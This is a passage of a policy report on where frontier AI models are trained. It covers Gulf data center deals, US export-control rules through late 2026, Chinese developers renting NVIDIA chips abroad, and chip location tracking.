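Brookings compares this dependence with the semiconductor industry's reliance on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. It calls the analogy imperfect and doubts that data centers will ever be as concentrated as chip factories.

An overseas data center is much easier to replace than Taiwan's chip factories. Many companies can build a data center wherever there is enough power and cooling, but few know how to make advanced chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build and perfect. Losing Taiwan's factories would also stop the supply of new chips, while losing a cluster destroys only the chips in it, which the factories can replace.

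The comparison fits a single developer better. If a company runs its largest training job at one foreign site and has no spare cluster, it depends almost entirely on that host, however many data centers other companies own. The comparison also applies to military commitments. Brookings suggests that concentrating training clusters abroad could lead the United States to take on new obligations to defend them.

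The two dependencies can reinforce each other. Replacement chips for a cluster in Abu Dhabi would come mainly from Taiwan. A crisis that stopped Taiwanese production would make every existing cluster harder to replace, which would strengthen the Gulf states' bargaining position at a time when the United States would be most vulnerable to pressure.

### What the host stands to lose

The UAE depends on the United States as well. Washington has to approve each yearly batch of its chips, and the UAE gave up AI ties with China in return for access to American technology. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the campus's unveiling that American companies would operate the data centers (UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*). Those companies could withdraw their staff and software. American forces also help defend the country, although their presence was one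 reason for Iran's attacks.

The UAE also has a reputation to protect. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. The UAE therefore has good reason not to frighten its remaining partners by pressuring one of them.

This makes open pressure unlikely while the UAE is still waiting for most of its chips. The restraint would weaken if another country could supply comparable chips, or once the campus was full, at least until its chips needed replacing. It does not deter Iran, which has no stake in the campus.

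The US government, rather than the developer, has most of the leverage over a host country. It might withhold chips to protect OpenAI's access to a cluster, or it might decide that an air base or an oil deal matters more. A French company renting compute in Abu Dhabi could expect even less help from Washington.

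## Rules and arguments about where frontier training should happen

Most frontier developers are American, and the United States controls exports of the chips they use, so American rules largely determine which countries can host a frontier training run. Those rules have changed several times since January 2025, and President Trump threatened another change in November 2026.

### Worldwide limits that never applied

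In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chip exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving those who accepted security conditions access to the best American models and to clusters large enough to train them.

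The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. Every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could import chips equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless the buyer had a special status. A local company with that status could buy up to 320,000.

American cloud companies could apply for a different status that let them build in most countries without a license for each shipment. Companies with this status had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined, and no more than 7% in any other country. A company with computing equal to a million H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of at most 70,000 in the UAE.

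The current plan for Stargate UAE would not have fit within these limits. Epoch AI rates the first 200 megawatts as equal to 253,000 H100s, so the full gigawatt would equal about 1.3 million, four times the maximum a local company could buy.

The diffusion rule also created an export control on the weights of closed models, those whose weights the developer has not published, if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers based in the United States or an allied country could keep such weights in most other countries if the site met security standards. The control also covered weights trained abroad on American chips, so a developer could not avoid it by moving the training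 run overseas.

Data centers with a special status had to meet a strict federal standard for cloud security and limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers. They also had to submit reports to and admit inspectors from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure whether parts of it still applied.

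### An export program in place of limits

Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025, promotes the export of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centers, models, applications and security measures for a particular country or region. The Commerce Department selects some of these packages, and the government can then support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

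Each proposal must state who will build, own and operate the data centers. The order sets no limit on the number of chips and no minimum share of computing for the United States. Packages must include security measures for the models and follow export law. However, the order sets no standard for protecting weights and doesn't address whether a foreign site may train frontier models. Officials can ask about these matters when they select a package or license its chips.

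Chavez (2025) writes in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that the order and the administration's AI Action Plan call for safeguards and enforceable oversight, but finds large gaps in how either would work. Chavez warns that without proper oversight, the exports could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf deals put this approach into practice, and some came before the order. The table shows what Chavez found about four of them in October 2025. The security duties marked "expected" had appeared in press reports but not in any published agreement.

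| Deal | Who operates the chips | Who may use them | Security duties | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Microsoft, inside G42's buildings | Screened customers, no Chinese entities | A binding agreement between the companies | A joint committee of the two companies; US export officials |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle run the AI systems, G42 the buildings | Not published | Expected: no Chinese technology or staff; activity logs | Expected: US inspectors |
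| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon; Humain builds models there | Not published | Export law and the companies' own rules | US export officials and the companies |
| NVIDIA and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Saudi government, industry and universities | Expected: no Chinese technology or staff; activity logs | Expected: US inspectors |

G42 made the most detailed commitments. It had worked with Huawei and other Chinese companies, which worried American officials when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In their agreement, G42 promised Microsoft that it would follow American export law and know who its customers were. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the UAE's courts. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault" to isolate the chips and weights from the rest of the building. G42 separately removed its Huawei equipment,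 sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and agreed to screen business partners against American sanctions lists.

These commitments have weaknesses for a developer worried about its model weights. The companies have never published the agreement, and they check their own compliance through a joint committee. The agreement also seems to cover only the parts of G42's data centers where Microsoft runs its cloud, so it wouldn't protect a training run that OpenAI carried out elsewhere on G42's property.

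The UAE's agreement with the US government, signed in May 2025, is much larger. It reportedly allows up to 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year, of which American companies would get 400,000 and G42 the rest. The UAE also promised to finance American data centers at least as large as those it builds at home, and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

Saudi Arabia had no comparable agreement in October 2025. Humain's first order from NVIDIA was 18,000 chips for a planned 500-megawatt cluster that it would own and operate. In November 2025, the Commerce Department cleared Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

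### What is in force in December 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into the group of countries it treats most favorably. The UAE is the only member of the group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

The exemption is narrower than some headlines suggested, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Chips can enter the UAE without a license only if the recipient and all users are UAE government agencies or on an approved list. The list includes G42, its cloud company Core42, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to Gulf Times and Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Exporters still have to check for sanctioned parties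 and forbidden uses and keep records, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

BIS justifies treating the UAE more favorably mainly by citing the country's military partnership with the United States, its American investments and its own export controls. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official explanation in the Federal Register, mentions an American export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to prevent diversion, but it does not discuss protecting model weights.

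The two approved Emirati companies must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to stay on the list. If G42 became American, US law would apply more easily to the operator of the site, which would help the US government check it but expose G42's customers to more American demands for data. The buildings and staff would remain under UAE law.

A second BIS rule, in force since November 19, formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its export category for model weights. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also requires licenses for chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the government's first policy response to a scandal involving NVIDIA's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Within days, NVIDIA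 halted shipments to South-East Asia (*Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown*, The National, 2026).

| Recipient | License for advanced chips? | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE government agencies | No | Every user must be a government agency or on the approved list |
| Approved companies in the UAE | No | The same; G42 and Core42 face the April 2027 deadline |
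| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | BIS intends to favor applications involving the investor MGX |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes | Exempt if the user's parent company is American and the exporter reports the sale |
| France, Britain, Japan and most other allies | Generally no | Forbidden uses and users still apply |
| Any data center that supplies substantial computing to Chinese companies | Yes | Case-by-case review, with an exception for product and content recommendations |

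No U.S. rule currently requires a minimum share of frontier training to take place domestically. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, so its details may change.

It is unclear whether a developer that only rents chips would need a place on the UAE list. The export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item. A French developer that rents time on G42's chips, for example, uses them without receiving them.

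The July rule also weakened US leverage over the UAE, because approved companies no longer need US permission for each shipment of chips. BIS could still remove a company from the list, but that is a more drastic step than delaying a shipment.

### A home state can withdraw access too

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The government used its authority over an American company, without seizing a data center or breaking any encryption.

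Although the order concerned the use of finished models rather than training, it weakens the assumption that a developer avoids political risk by training at home. A developer's own government can restrict its models everywhere, not just cut off one site as a foreign government can. Removing the diffusion rule's category for weights doesn't necessarily prevent another such order, since BIS can also impose a license requirement on a particular company by letter.

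Policy toward foreign sites is just as unpredictable. On November 20, four months after his administration made it easier for American companies to build in the UAE, Trump said he wouldn't allow companies to build data centers in other countries. He then said they could, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026).

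A new tax would normally need an act of Congress. It might also not apply to the largest foreign project, Stargate UAE, because G42 is building and paying for it, while OpenAI would use it. But a developer choosing a site for the next ten years has to plan for a government that could reverse its position within months.

### Keeping training at home

Trump is the most powerful supporter of training only in the United States. At a November news conference, he said, "We're going to keep it all in this country" (Hale, 2026), and that the most advanced AI must remain in American hands.

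The strongest security argument for this policy is that, besides keeping weights away from foreign governments, it makes the training site easier to protect. RAND expects that only developers working with national security agencies could withstand the strongest state attackers. Those agencies can vet staff, share secret intelligence about threats and send police much more easily if the site is in the United States than if it is in Abu Dhabi. The developer's guards don't need visas to work at an American site, and a foreign government can't hold its spare parts at customs. An American site is also far from the drones that damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

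Training at home doesn't guarantee an honest host. An attack like DDRop needs only one visit to a server, whether the server is in Virginia or Abu Dhabi. A rule requiring training at home would also exclude developers from countries without enough power or chips, unless they trained in the United States and accepted American jurisdiction.

### Adding close allies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the largest clusters should be in the United States or close democratic allies. He warned that a dictatorship hosting one could steal the model's weights or seize the machines. Similar reasoning underlay the diffusion rule, which required approved American cloud companies to keep three-quarters of their computing in the United States and allied countries.

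Allies offer additional land, electricity and builders, and many already share intelligence with the United States. A developer can challenge an ally's government in independent courts, although this can be slow and secretive, as it was for Apple in Britain. An ally is less likely to help a rival of the United States, but it might well want a copy of the best model for its own security services. Brookings lists data localization rules, which require companies to keep certain data in the country, among the ways allies' legal systems can conflict with American interests.

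Moving training to allied countries may not solve the power shortage that makes foreign sites attractive. The United States already supplies power to new projects faster than most countries, so a developer that moved to an ally could wait even longer. The policy makes most sense for allies with spare electricity and a grid connection ready to use.

### Building with Gulf partners

In 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended the Gulf agreements by arguing that refusing to sell rich countries American chips would push them toward China. Chavez also supports such partnerships, but only with firm oversight. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can offer energy, capital and quick decisions, and American companies get new customers. If American companies run the computing, they can influence who uses it and how.

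Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a memo to staff that the company opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He also explained in the memo, which *Wired* reported in July 2025, why Anthropic would still seek investment from the region.

Amodei's position shows that a developer can accept Gulf capital without training its models in the Gulf. The UAE's investments in the United States exceed $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register. A Gulf fund that buys part of a data center in Texas gets a share of the profits without giving its government police powers over the building. The funds may still prefer projects at home, so a developer that refuses to build there could receive less money or pay more for it.

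The agreements also cover arrangements with very different risks. When Microsoft runs its own cloud inside a G42 building, an American company is in charge of the machines, although G42 still controls the building. Humain plans to own and operate its NVIDIA clusters itself, so a developer training a frontier model on them would be hosted by a company that the Saudi state owns and the crown prince chairs.

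### Serving abroad and training at home

Brookings argues that the United States should decide which workloads and assets can go to which countries, instead of accepting or rejecting foreign sites as a whole. It hasn't endorsed a particular division, but the most obvious one would keep training at home and let developers serve finished models abroad. Amodei's objection to large training clusters is broadly consistent with that division.

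This division keeps servers close to users and limits the harm a foreign host can do, since the developer can replace a served copy of the model that the host has altered. In a seizure, the developer would lose some capacity but not an unfinished training run.

But serving a model abroad still places its finished weights there, and many thieves want those weights. Developers could reduce this risk by serving only their older or weaker models in less trusted countries, though customers there would get a worse product.

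The line between training a model and running it has also become harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights according to how good they are. Producing those answers is the same kind of computing as serving users, so a foreign site could do much of a training run's work while officially only running a model. Brookings counts such computing as part of frontier development when it is done for research. Besides forbidding "training", a rule would therefore have to specify which models a site may hold and how their output may be used.

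This policy could become cheaper if AI's energy use shifts from training models to running them, but forecasters disagree about whether this is happening. The International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift, and McKinsey expects running models to take more energy than training from 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear in 2025, since growing demand for AI might also lead developers to train larger models. If McKinsey is right, developers could keep all training at home and still send more than half of their computing abroad.

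### Whether American power is really short

All the arguments for foreign sites become stronger if developers can't find enough electricity at home. OpenAI has announced plans with NVIDIA and Broadcom for 20 gigawatts of new computing, according to AGSI. That is about ten times what OpenAI's fleet used at the end of 2025. Data centers are likely to account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand through 2030.

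Equipment is one bottleneck. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted some foreign grid equipment. AGSI points out that these restrictions, meant to make the grid safer, could lengthen the wait for new data centers. That could strengthen the case for building abroad, where the developer would face greater security risks.

The high price of American electricity seems to be a smaller problem for developers than getting it soon enough. The generators Anthropic bought in November cost about $2 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimates a cost of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt at Stargate UAE. Even at twice the price Anthropic paid, generators for a gigawatt would cost about $4 billion, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate.

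The Gulf also couldn't replace American construction. The UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus and the more than 6 gigawatts planned by Humain would together use about 100 terawatt-hours a year if they ran constantly, while the IEA expects data centers worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Gulf sites could still matter a great deal to a developer that needs a gigawatt next year.

Data center developers may find it harder to get local consent than generators. An Annenberg survey found that opposition to new data centers in people's own communities rose from 49% to 61% within four months in 2026. Nearly 70% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opposed. Some states are considering moratoriums on construction, and some governors want to tax data centers' energy use.

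This opposition became a national political problem in November. Republicans did badly in midterm elections in which many voters objected to the pace of construction, Rainey reports. Trump then urged communities to accept data centers in return for lower taxes, saying that the companies would build their own power plants. The tax he has threatened to impose on foreign sites would increase demand for American sites just as voters were becoming less willing to accept them.

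Electricity in the United States is scarce in the short term and in particular places, but there is little evidence that the country can't supply its frontier training runs. Training needs only part of the industry's computing, and developers can put it wherever electricity is available. A government that considered domestic training essential could give those runs priority over other data centers, but it would then have to persuade nearby communities to accept the facilities that host them.

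### What officials can verify

In 2025, Sacks dismissed fears of smuggling from Gulf data centers by pointing out that AI servers are enormous racks that an inspector can count. His argument is sound for chips that stay in their racks. At 72 chips per rack, 500,000 chips would fill about 6,900 racks. If each check took one inspector five minutes, four inspectors could check them all in about a month.

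Counting racks doesn't show who uses them or whether anyone has copied the weights. Customer screening and activity logs can help identify users, provided that inspectors can trust the logs and trace the owners behind a customer. They don't reveal whether the weights were copied, because a host can copy a cryptographic key without moving any chips. The published descriptions of the Gulf agreements deal mainly with keeping chips and computing away from China, not with protecting an American developer from the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

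A developer that wanted such protection would need stronger terms, such as its own staff beside the servers and the right to stop a run without the host's approval. The US government has more bargaining power than any developer and could make these terms a condition of the chip exports. It used some of that power to get G42 to remove Chinese equipment, and the July rule has since given approved companies most of what they wanted.

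### Whether a refused partner would turn to China

G42's history supports both sides of this dispute. The company had close ties with Chinese suppliers, so the threat that it might return to them was credible. But it gave up those ties to obtain American chips, which suggests that Washington could demand a lot in return for access.

Chinese suppliers also had few chips to offer relative to the Gulf's plans. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for use in China. The UAE's agreement alone allowed for 500,000 NVIDIA chips a year. But Chavez warned that China's chips and cloud services were improving quickly, so a refusal might hurt the United States more in a few years than it would have in 2025.

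Selling chips to the Gulf and training American frontier models there are separate decisions. The United States could supply G42 with enough chips so that it doesn't buy from Huawei, while telling American developers to keep their most valuable training runs in the United States. The UAE would lose some prestige and revenue, but it could use the chips for its own models or rent them to others. Training those American models in the United States would reduce the risk to their weights, but not the risk that the UAE becomes a stronger AI power itself.

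Gulf technology companies might even benefit if American developers stayed away. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give them an advantage. They would still depend on American chips, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, warns that the turmoil at NVIDIA could disrupt their plans. That dependence gives the UAE reason to stay on good terms with the United States and to want a second supplier.

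## Chinese developers on foreign compute and American chips

A Chinese developer that trains abroad has most of the problems of a French developer in Abu Dhabi, and the United States, which makes its chips, is also trying to stop it. The United States requires a license to sell NVIDIA's best chips to Chinese companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes official guidance from May 2026 confirming that the license requirement also covers their foreign subsidiaries. Until November, however, a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips from someone else.

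### Who rents, and from whom

Training a model abroad and running it in China is known in Chinese as *waixun neitui*. Data center staff told Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), that many Chinese AI companies had settled on this arrangement. Much of the foreign capacity they use is in Southeast Asia. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data center capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, though Chinese companies use only some of it.

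A *New York Times* analysis found that companies with Chinese part-owners or customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with such ties. The American firm Bain Capital, for example, helped establish Bridge Data Centres, which opened a Malaysian site for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in 2022.

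| Developer | Where | Host | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | Norway | Nscale, a British company | A company filing shows access to over 2,000 B200 chips |
| Tencent | Indonesia | Nscale | Unnamed sources describe a deal for 6,000 GB300 chips |
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Megaspeed, a Singapore company | The *Times* calls Alibaba its main customer and financial backer |
| Moonshot AI | Thailand | Not named | A White House official alleges the use of GB300 chips |
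| Moonshot AI | China | Not named | Documents describe a lease of 32 B300 servers; Moonshot disputes them |

The Norwegian lease is the best documented. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance rents from Nscale through a Singapore subsidiary, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's leases to Chinese companies total about $3 billion, according to a *Financial Times* account summarized in *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Nscale also has its $45 billion deal with Anthropic, so the same host serves both American and Chinese developers.

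A lease shows that a company can use the chips, but not what it uses them for. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos and answer chatbot users, as well as to train models. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, but neither company has published a list of its training sites.

The case against Moonshot is more contested. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying the company had acquired GB300 servers and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Buying the servers without a license would break American rules. Renting them in Thailand was probably legal at the time, at least on *Caijing*'s reading of the law, unless the customer was on a sanctions list or hid its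 identity. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) attributes the claim about servers inside China to documents that Bloomberg obtained.

Researchers have also reported traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Even if the researchers are right, the traces wouldn't show whether the developers smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad.

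### Taking the data out and the model home

In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each in their suitcases. The drives held 80 TB of data for training an AI model on about 300 rented servers. The engineers planned to take the trained model back to China.

Flying data in suitcases can be faster than sending it over a cable. Sending 80 TB would take 74 days at 100 megabits per second but about 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second, so a large company with a good private line has less reason to fly it. Bringing the trained weights back is easier because they take up less space. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 5.6 TB at two bytes each.

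Chinese law limits what can go in the suitcase. Under rules from 2024, a company generally needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it sends any of the following abroad:

- data that the state classes as "important"
- personal information on more than a million people in a year
- sensitive personal information, such as medical records, on more than 10,000 people in a year

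These rules matter less for general web text than for user conversations and customer records, which companies often want for fine-tuning. A developer might therefore do the first phase of training in Malaysia and the later phases in China, where it has fewer good chips. It would then need software that works well on the chips in both places.

### What the host and Washington can do

The host in Malaysia or Norway can observe a Chinese developer in the same ways it can observe any other customer, and the same attacks could expose the developer's keys. Confidential computing offers less assurance against the US government than against the host, because American companies sign the firmware and the attestation reports. A Chinese company abroad is also a plausible target for American surveillance under section 702.

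A developer that publishes its finished weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, would lose little if someone stole them. It would lose more if a host copied its data, its training code or an unreleased model.

Losing access to the machines is the more immediate risk. Under the BIS rule of November 19, data centers that already supplied substantial computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A 90-day training run that started the day after the rule took effect would not finish before that deadline.

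Chinese companies had expected new restrictions. A week before the rule took effect, some were asking foreign data centers to reserve capacity for them, according to three unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips at European cloud companies (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). A reservation is of little use if the host can't get a license, and turning to Europe doesn't avoid the rule, which applies to data centers using the controlled chips anywhere in the world.

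Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the restrictions would reduce the advanced computing available to Chinese companies and slow work on their next models. The statement is good evidence that foreign compute had become important to these companies, although Lau has some reason to prepare investors for bad news.

### The H20 and hidden controls

Developers that own American chips in China also worry that the chips could be shut down remotely. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with American limits. About two weeks earlier, NVIDIA had announced that the U.S. government would let it resume H20 sales. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described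 NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that the chips contained no kill switches or spyware either. Reber argued that building in such controls would endanger everyone because hackers could find and use them.

The CAC doesn't appear to have published any technical evidence, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a hidden tracking or shutdown function in the H20. But the suspicion is hard to dismiss completely because NVIDIA keeps much of its firmware and driver code closed, which left gaps in Gu and colleagues' review of the H100. This secrecy is a reason for an independent inspection, but it isn't evidence of a back door.

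The regulator and NVIDIA also each had something to gain, since Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep a large market. A secret switch would be a huge commercial risk for NVIDIA, though the United States might still find one useful in a crisis.

A back door in American chips would matter much more to a data center in Shanghai than to a Chinese developer renting compute in Johor, because the host in Johor can already turn off the machines.

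### Checking where a chip is

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The bill would require exported advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location, and would require exporters to report diverted chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

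The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

NVIDIA acted first, and on November 30 began requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a system that reports the identity and location of NVIDIA products. BIS can audit the results, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The system already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, far fewer than the 500,000 a year in the UAE's agreement.

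EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system uses data from the servers and the time messages take to travel. Signals cover about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives t milliseconds after a server sends a question, the chip can be at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometers

away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometers of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but they can't make it seem closer. The result also depends on the reply really coming from that chip, which is why the system has to verify identity as well as distance.

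A case from Shanghai shows why Washington wants these checks. A system with 72 Blackwell GPUs was found there, and the server maker Gigabyte traced it to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Chinese documents indicate that someone had used the system as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. A location check could have revealed the move if the software was still running and someone acted on its report.

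Fleet Intelligence does part of what the Chinese regulator feared, but NVIDIA announced it publicly, and it works only if the data center operator installs it. These accounts don't describe a remote shutdown. A location check also can't detect a company in Beijing renting chips in Johor, because the chips are where they are supposed to be.

### Closing the remote route

Export controls are meant to limit the computing available to Chinese developers, but developers can also use chips remotely without importing them. BIS argues that this remote access lets companies train models that could support weapons development, cyberattacks and espionage. The *Times* cites Alibaba, which co-founded an AI laboratory linked to the Chinese military.

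For a government that wants to prevent a particular model from being trained, letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad and monitoring their use is a weak substitute for refusing the rentals. A developer can take a finished model home, and cutting off the chips afterward doesn't get the model back. There is still a reasonable case for allowing rentals. The United States can put pressure on the owner of a chip in Malaysia, which it can't do with a smuggled rack in Shanghai. Blocking rentals could also make smuggling more attractive and give Chinese chipmakers more customers.

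| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed customer rule for American cloud companies, January 2024 | Identify foreign customers and report some large training runs | Apparently never completed |
| Rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Screen remote users and list those with Chinese parent companies | In force for licensed sales |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export control law to remote access | Passed the House 369–22 in January; not law |
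| BIS remote-access rule | License above a computing threshold; check customers' ownership | In force since November 19; open for comment |

The January 2026 rule covers chips that the United States is willing to license for sale in China. According to the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen out unauthorized remote users.

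The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over chip rentals. It was pending in the Senate in August, when *Caijing* wrote about it, and Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) still described it as a bill in mid-November. BIS then used its existing powers. A law would be harder for a later administration to reverse and for a cloud company to challenge in court.

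The November rule applies when one data center, or several linked ones, has a combined "total processing performance" above 12,000,000. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a GB300 about 60,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Tencent's reported deal in Indonesia would be 30 times the threshold. The threshold is only about 1% of a cluster of 72,000 H100s, so the rule will also cover many projects far from the frontier.

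Hosts and chip exporters must now find out who directly or indirectly owns a customer. A Singapore subsidiary is easy to trace to ByteDance if a public register lists its parent, but much harder if nominees hold the shares. Smaller hosts may refuse customers whose owners they can't identify. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which leaves hosts unsure about contracts they signed in good faith.

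The rule's effect will depend on how many licenses BIS grants before February. The US government has also put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on an export control list, according to inews24's *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단* (2026).

### Training on Chinese chips

A developer can avoid foreign hosts by training at home on Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. It would then depend on companies subject to China's intelligence law, but a developer based in Beijing is already subject to that law. The CAC has also pushed companies toward Chinese chips, reportedly telling large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China. Moonshot allegedly had to get around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls to obtain its Blackwell systems (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi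 K3*).

Large models can be trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025, Huawei described training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 of them. Switching is still difficult for a company whose engineers have spent years tuning their code for NVIDIA chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to NVIDIA for training after persistent technical problems.

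The larger obstacle is supply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as NVIDIA's that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These are forecasts by a supporter of export controls, but the chips' specifications also show a wide gap. Huawei plans for its Ascend 950 to perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about a fifth of a GB300's speed. Tencent would need roughly 30,000 Ascend 950s to match the 6,000 chips in its reported Indonesian deal, even if the larger cluster worked just as efficiently.

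Chinese chips are therefore more likely to replace NVIDIA's first in serving finished models, which a company can divide among many smaller groups of chips. ByteDance reportedly plans to buy at least 50,000 chips for this purpose from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). The NVIDIA chips this frees in China can go to training, which would partly make up for the capacity Chinese developers lose abroad.
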